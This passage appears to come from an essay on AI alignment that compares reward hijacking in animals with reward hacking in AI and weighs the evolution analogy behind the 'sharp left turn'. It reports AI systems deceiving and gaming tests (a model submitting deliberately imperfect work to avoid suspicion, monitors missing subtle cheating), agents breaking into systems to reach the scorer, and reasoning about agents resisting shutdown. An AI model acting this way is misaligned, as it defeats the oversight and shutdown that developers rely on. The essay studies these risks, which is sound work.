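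Brains became vulnerable to hijacking long before any animal evolved the ability to mislead an observer this way. AI systems don't have to develop in that order. A language model learns about graders and tests before it receives any reward, so it may learn how to hide reward-seeking before it starts seeking reward. Claude Mythos submitted a deliberately imperfect solution to avoid suspicion, a kind of deception far beyond a rat's abilities.

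The value of a clean test result depends on how often a reward-seeking system would give itself away. Suppose developers think a system is as likely to seek reward as not, and that their test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches a reward-seeking system with probability d, then after a clean result

chance that the system seeks reward = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

If the system behaves as openly as a rat, d might be 0.9, and a clean result reduces the chance from 50% to about 9%. If the system is good at recognising tests, d might be 0.2, and the chance falls only to 44%. This conclusion is more moderate than the one that worries Danaher. Good behaviour lowers the chance unless d is zero, but it does so by less as systems get better at spotting tests.

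An AI could also have a harmful aim without hiding anything. If it valued only smiles, it might sincerely try to make people happy as long as that was the best way it knew to produce smiles. It would pass any test for deception, and its developers might stop worrying. As with the apes, the problems would begin when it found a better way to get what it valued.

### Two ways to compare evolution with training

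The third premise is the weakest, because people compare evolution with AI training in two ways. Soares compares evolution to the training process and the animal to the finished model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, prefers to compare evolution to writing the reward function, the rule that determines what gets rewarded. In his comparison, training happens during the animal's lifetime, as it pursues those rewards.

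| | Evolution as the trainer | Evolution as the author of a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the training score | Fitness | The brain's reward signal |
| Counterpart of training | Selection over many generations | Learning within one lifetime |
| Counterpart of a rat starving at a lever | A model pursuing some other aim at the expense of its score | A model scoring well without doing the task |
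| What weak AI systems should show | Odd fixations that training happened to leave behind | Reward hacking, and tampering if they can reach the scorer |

If evolution is the trainer, an animal that works for a drug is neglecting what its training selected for. The equivalent AI would neglect its score. OpenAI's goblin-fixated models are closer to this than models that trick their graders. Taken literally, the story about apes and condoms predicts that AI systems will have misaligned aims, but it gives no reason to expect reward-seeking to be one of them. The argument from animals with hijacked reward circuits works only if evolution is treated as the designer of the reward function.

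In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that treating evolution as the trainer is a serious mistake. A brain makes perhaps two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution adjusts the genes once. When a person dies, everything their brain has learned is lost except what culture passes on. Even if culture keeps only a ten-thousandth of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. In Pope's view, this explains why human abilities rose so suddenly. AI developers don't throw away nearly all of their systems' learning in this way, so they couldn't get a similar jump by starting to keep it.

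Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are like separate training runs, because each person learns afresh from rewards, rather than like a single model trained in one environment and deployed in another. The drug experiments fit this description well, since most of Deneau's monkeys had never been given the drugs before and learned to want them in the cubicle.

But the monkeys' reward circuits did come from an earlier environment without injected cocaine. A developer can make a similar mistake by writing a score that works for weak models but fails when a stronger one finds the flaw. Pope's argument is good evidence against a sudden leap in ability like the human one, but a system could still become capable enough to exploit flaws in its reward function. Developers do have a big advantage, because they can rewrite a bad score partway through training, while evolution, as Pope notes,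 never intervenes when an animal is learning the wrong thing.

Pope also expects developers' methods for controlling models to keep working through most advances in capability. Pope lists eight such methods and eleven technical advances, expects none of the 88 pairings to fail catastrophically, and recommends testing pairs picked at random. This proposal is sensible, but many of the advances, such as spreading training across cheaper chips, have little to do with whether a model can find flaws in its score.

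Byrnes also considers human evolution a poor analogy for AI and is trying to work out what reward circuitry would produce an AI with good aims. Human reward circuitry is complicated, and Byrnes guesses that a reasonably full description of the hypothalamus alone would take a few thousand lines of simplified code. Byrnes is also open to the possibility that no good design for AI exists. The comparison with lifetime learning suits the reinforcement stage of AI training fairly well. It suits the earlier stage much less, because the AI then learns from a large body of human writing, and a rat has no comparable training before it first presses a lever.

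### Did evolution fail?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell rejects the idea that human evolution is an example of failure. He argues that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by copies of their genes. If intelligence usually led animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by clever species that had died out, but nobody has found any.

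Commenters replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene that slightly helps its carriers while slightly reducing everyone's reproduction will spread, even if it drives the species to extinction. Selection was therefore not favouring a large human population. They added that many people knowingly have fewer children than they could. Cannell answered that humans score well by any reasonable measure.

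Cannell is right that a species can flourish while many of its members fail, and calls such individual failures irrelevant at the species level. They would matter much more for AI. Rats differ in how they respond to cocaine, so some become addicted and others don't. But a company may run a vast number of copies of a single model, and all of them would share any weakness found in one.

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, accepts the inference from evolution that a system's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount when its circumstances change, but rejects the claim that it will shift by a catastrophic amount by default. Sotala points out that people still do recognisably human things, such as having children, exploring and making art. Evolution also had no single consistent target. It can favour bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote, and later favour bacteria that produce neither,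 whereas the Go-playing program AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout its training.

A critic replied that abstract drives such as curiosity and the fear of death can lead to entirely new actions, like eradicating smallpox. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood that and perhaps cheered. They probably would have, but a familiar motive doesn't guarantee a good result. Our ancestors would also have understood the wish for relief that leads someone to inject heroin. The flies that passed up sugar were approaching a smell they had learned to like, which is ordinary behavior for a fly.

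The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks animals offer AI developers both encouragement and a warning. Genes are simple and slow, yet they build quick, clever brains that mostly behave in ways that spread the genes. Miller thinks specialisation helps, because animals have separate motives for activities such as feeding, mating and avoiding predators. A brain with fitness as its single goal would be too vulnerable to reward hacking, among other problems. But selection took 540 million years and quadrillions of failures to produce today's animals, and AI developers can't risk that many failures.

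Byrnes replied that the number of failures is no evidence either way, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including problems an engineer would find easy. Specialisation may also protect animals less than Miller suggests. Hunger and sex drive were partly separate in Olds's rats, but cocaine raises dopamine whatever the animal needs. Likewise, scoring a model on 12 separate qualities would offer little protection if the model could edit the file that holds all the scores.

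### A captured animal seeks no power

Even a visible failure may be a poor guide to dangerous ones. A rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation instead of eating gets weaker, and it doesn't stop the experimenter from switching off the current. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that some AI systems might be similarly limited. A reinforcement learning agent that cares only about its expected reward may take over its reward function, and it may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. If this were true of all reward-seeking AI, hijacking would make a system safer.

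Animals will go to trouble for reward, as Olds's rats did when they crossed an electrified grid, but those rewards were close at hand. An animal or AI has a reason to protect its future supply of reward only if it cares enough about the future, which depends on the discount factor γ.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on every step, and on each step there is a chance c that someone will cut off the supply for good. The value of its position, counting the current reward, is

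V = 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − c))

If c is 1%, an impatient agent with γ = 0.5 values its position at 1.98, compared with 2 if the supply were completely safe. It would give up only 0.02 of a reward to remove the threat. A patient agent with γ = 0.99 values its position at about 50, compared with 100 if the supply were completely safe, so it would give up nearly 50 rewards to remove the same threat.

Besides patience, the agent needs to know about the threat and have some way to remove it. A rat has neither the knowledge nor the means, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about a system that plans ahead and knows who can switch it off. Soares expects capable systems to resist shutdown by default, whatever habits their developers trained into them, because surviving helps with almost any goal.

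Chasing a score also doesn't weaken a model the way starvation weakens a rat. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face sought more access because they were interested in how the scorer worked, whether or not they were seeking reward in the strict sense.

### Would developers act on the warning?

An early failure helps only if developers deal with its cause. Soares imagines a company whose AI learns to let certain characters remove it from video games, not to strip-mine in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Soares expects real developers to gain the same false sense of security as their systems improve on such tests. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't mean an enhanced chimpanzee would be any more willing to give up its hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of fitness.

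This view is hard to test, as Soares partly admits. People who are sceptical now will probably stay so until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence that Soares expects has already appeared. Soares might reconsider if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but did not say which levels. Models have become far more capable since 2022 without an obvious sharp left turn. That should count somewhat against the theory, though it is hard to say how much because nobody set the levels in advance.

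The mouse experiments give a more concrete reason for caution. Shocks made some mice stop working for light, but researchers could make such mice start again by increasing the activity of one brain connection. The shocks had stopped the behavior but had apparently left much of the attraction in place.

Training against visible cheating could have a similar effect. Suppose a model cheats crudely on 5% of its attempts and subtly on another 5%, and a monitor catches all the crude cheating and none of the subtle kind. If developers penalise whatever the monitor catches, training will remove the crude cheating but may strengthen the subtle kind, which still scores well. The measured rate falls from 5% to zero, while the model continues to cheat on at least 5% of its attempts. It would be safer to fix the tasks so that cheating no longer raises the score, and to keep a second monitor that is not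 used in training.

Researchers have not ignored the warnings so far, and developers can already stop some reward hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour. It is harder to show that a remedy has addressed the cause, and o3's improvement on the record-falsifying test did not settle whether the cause had been addressed.
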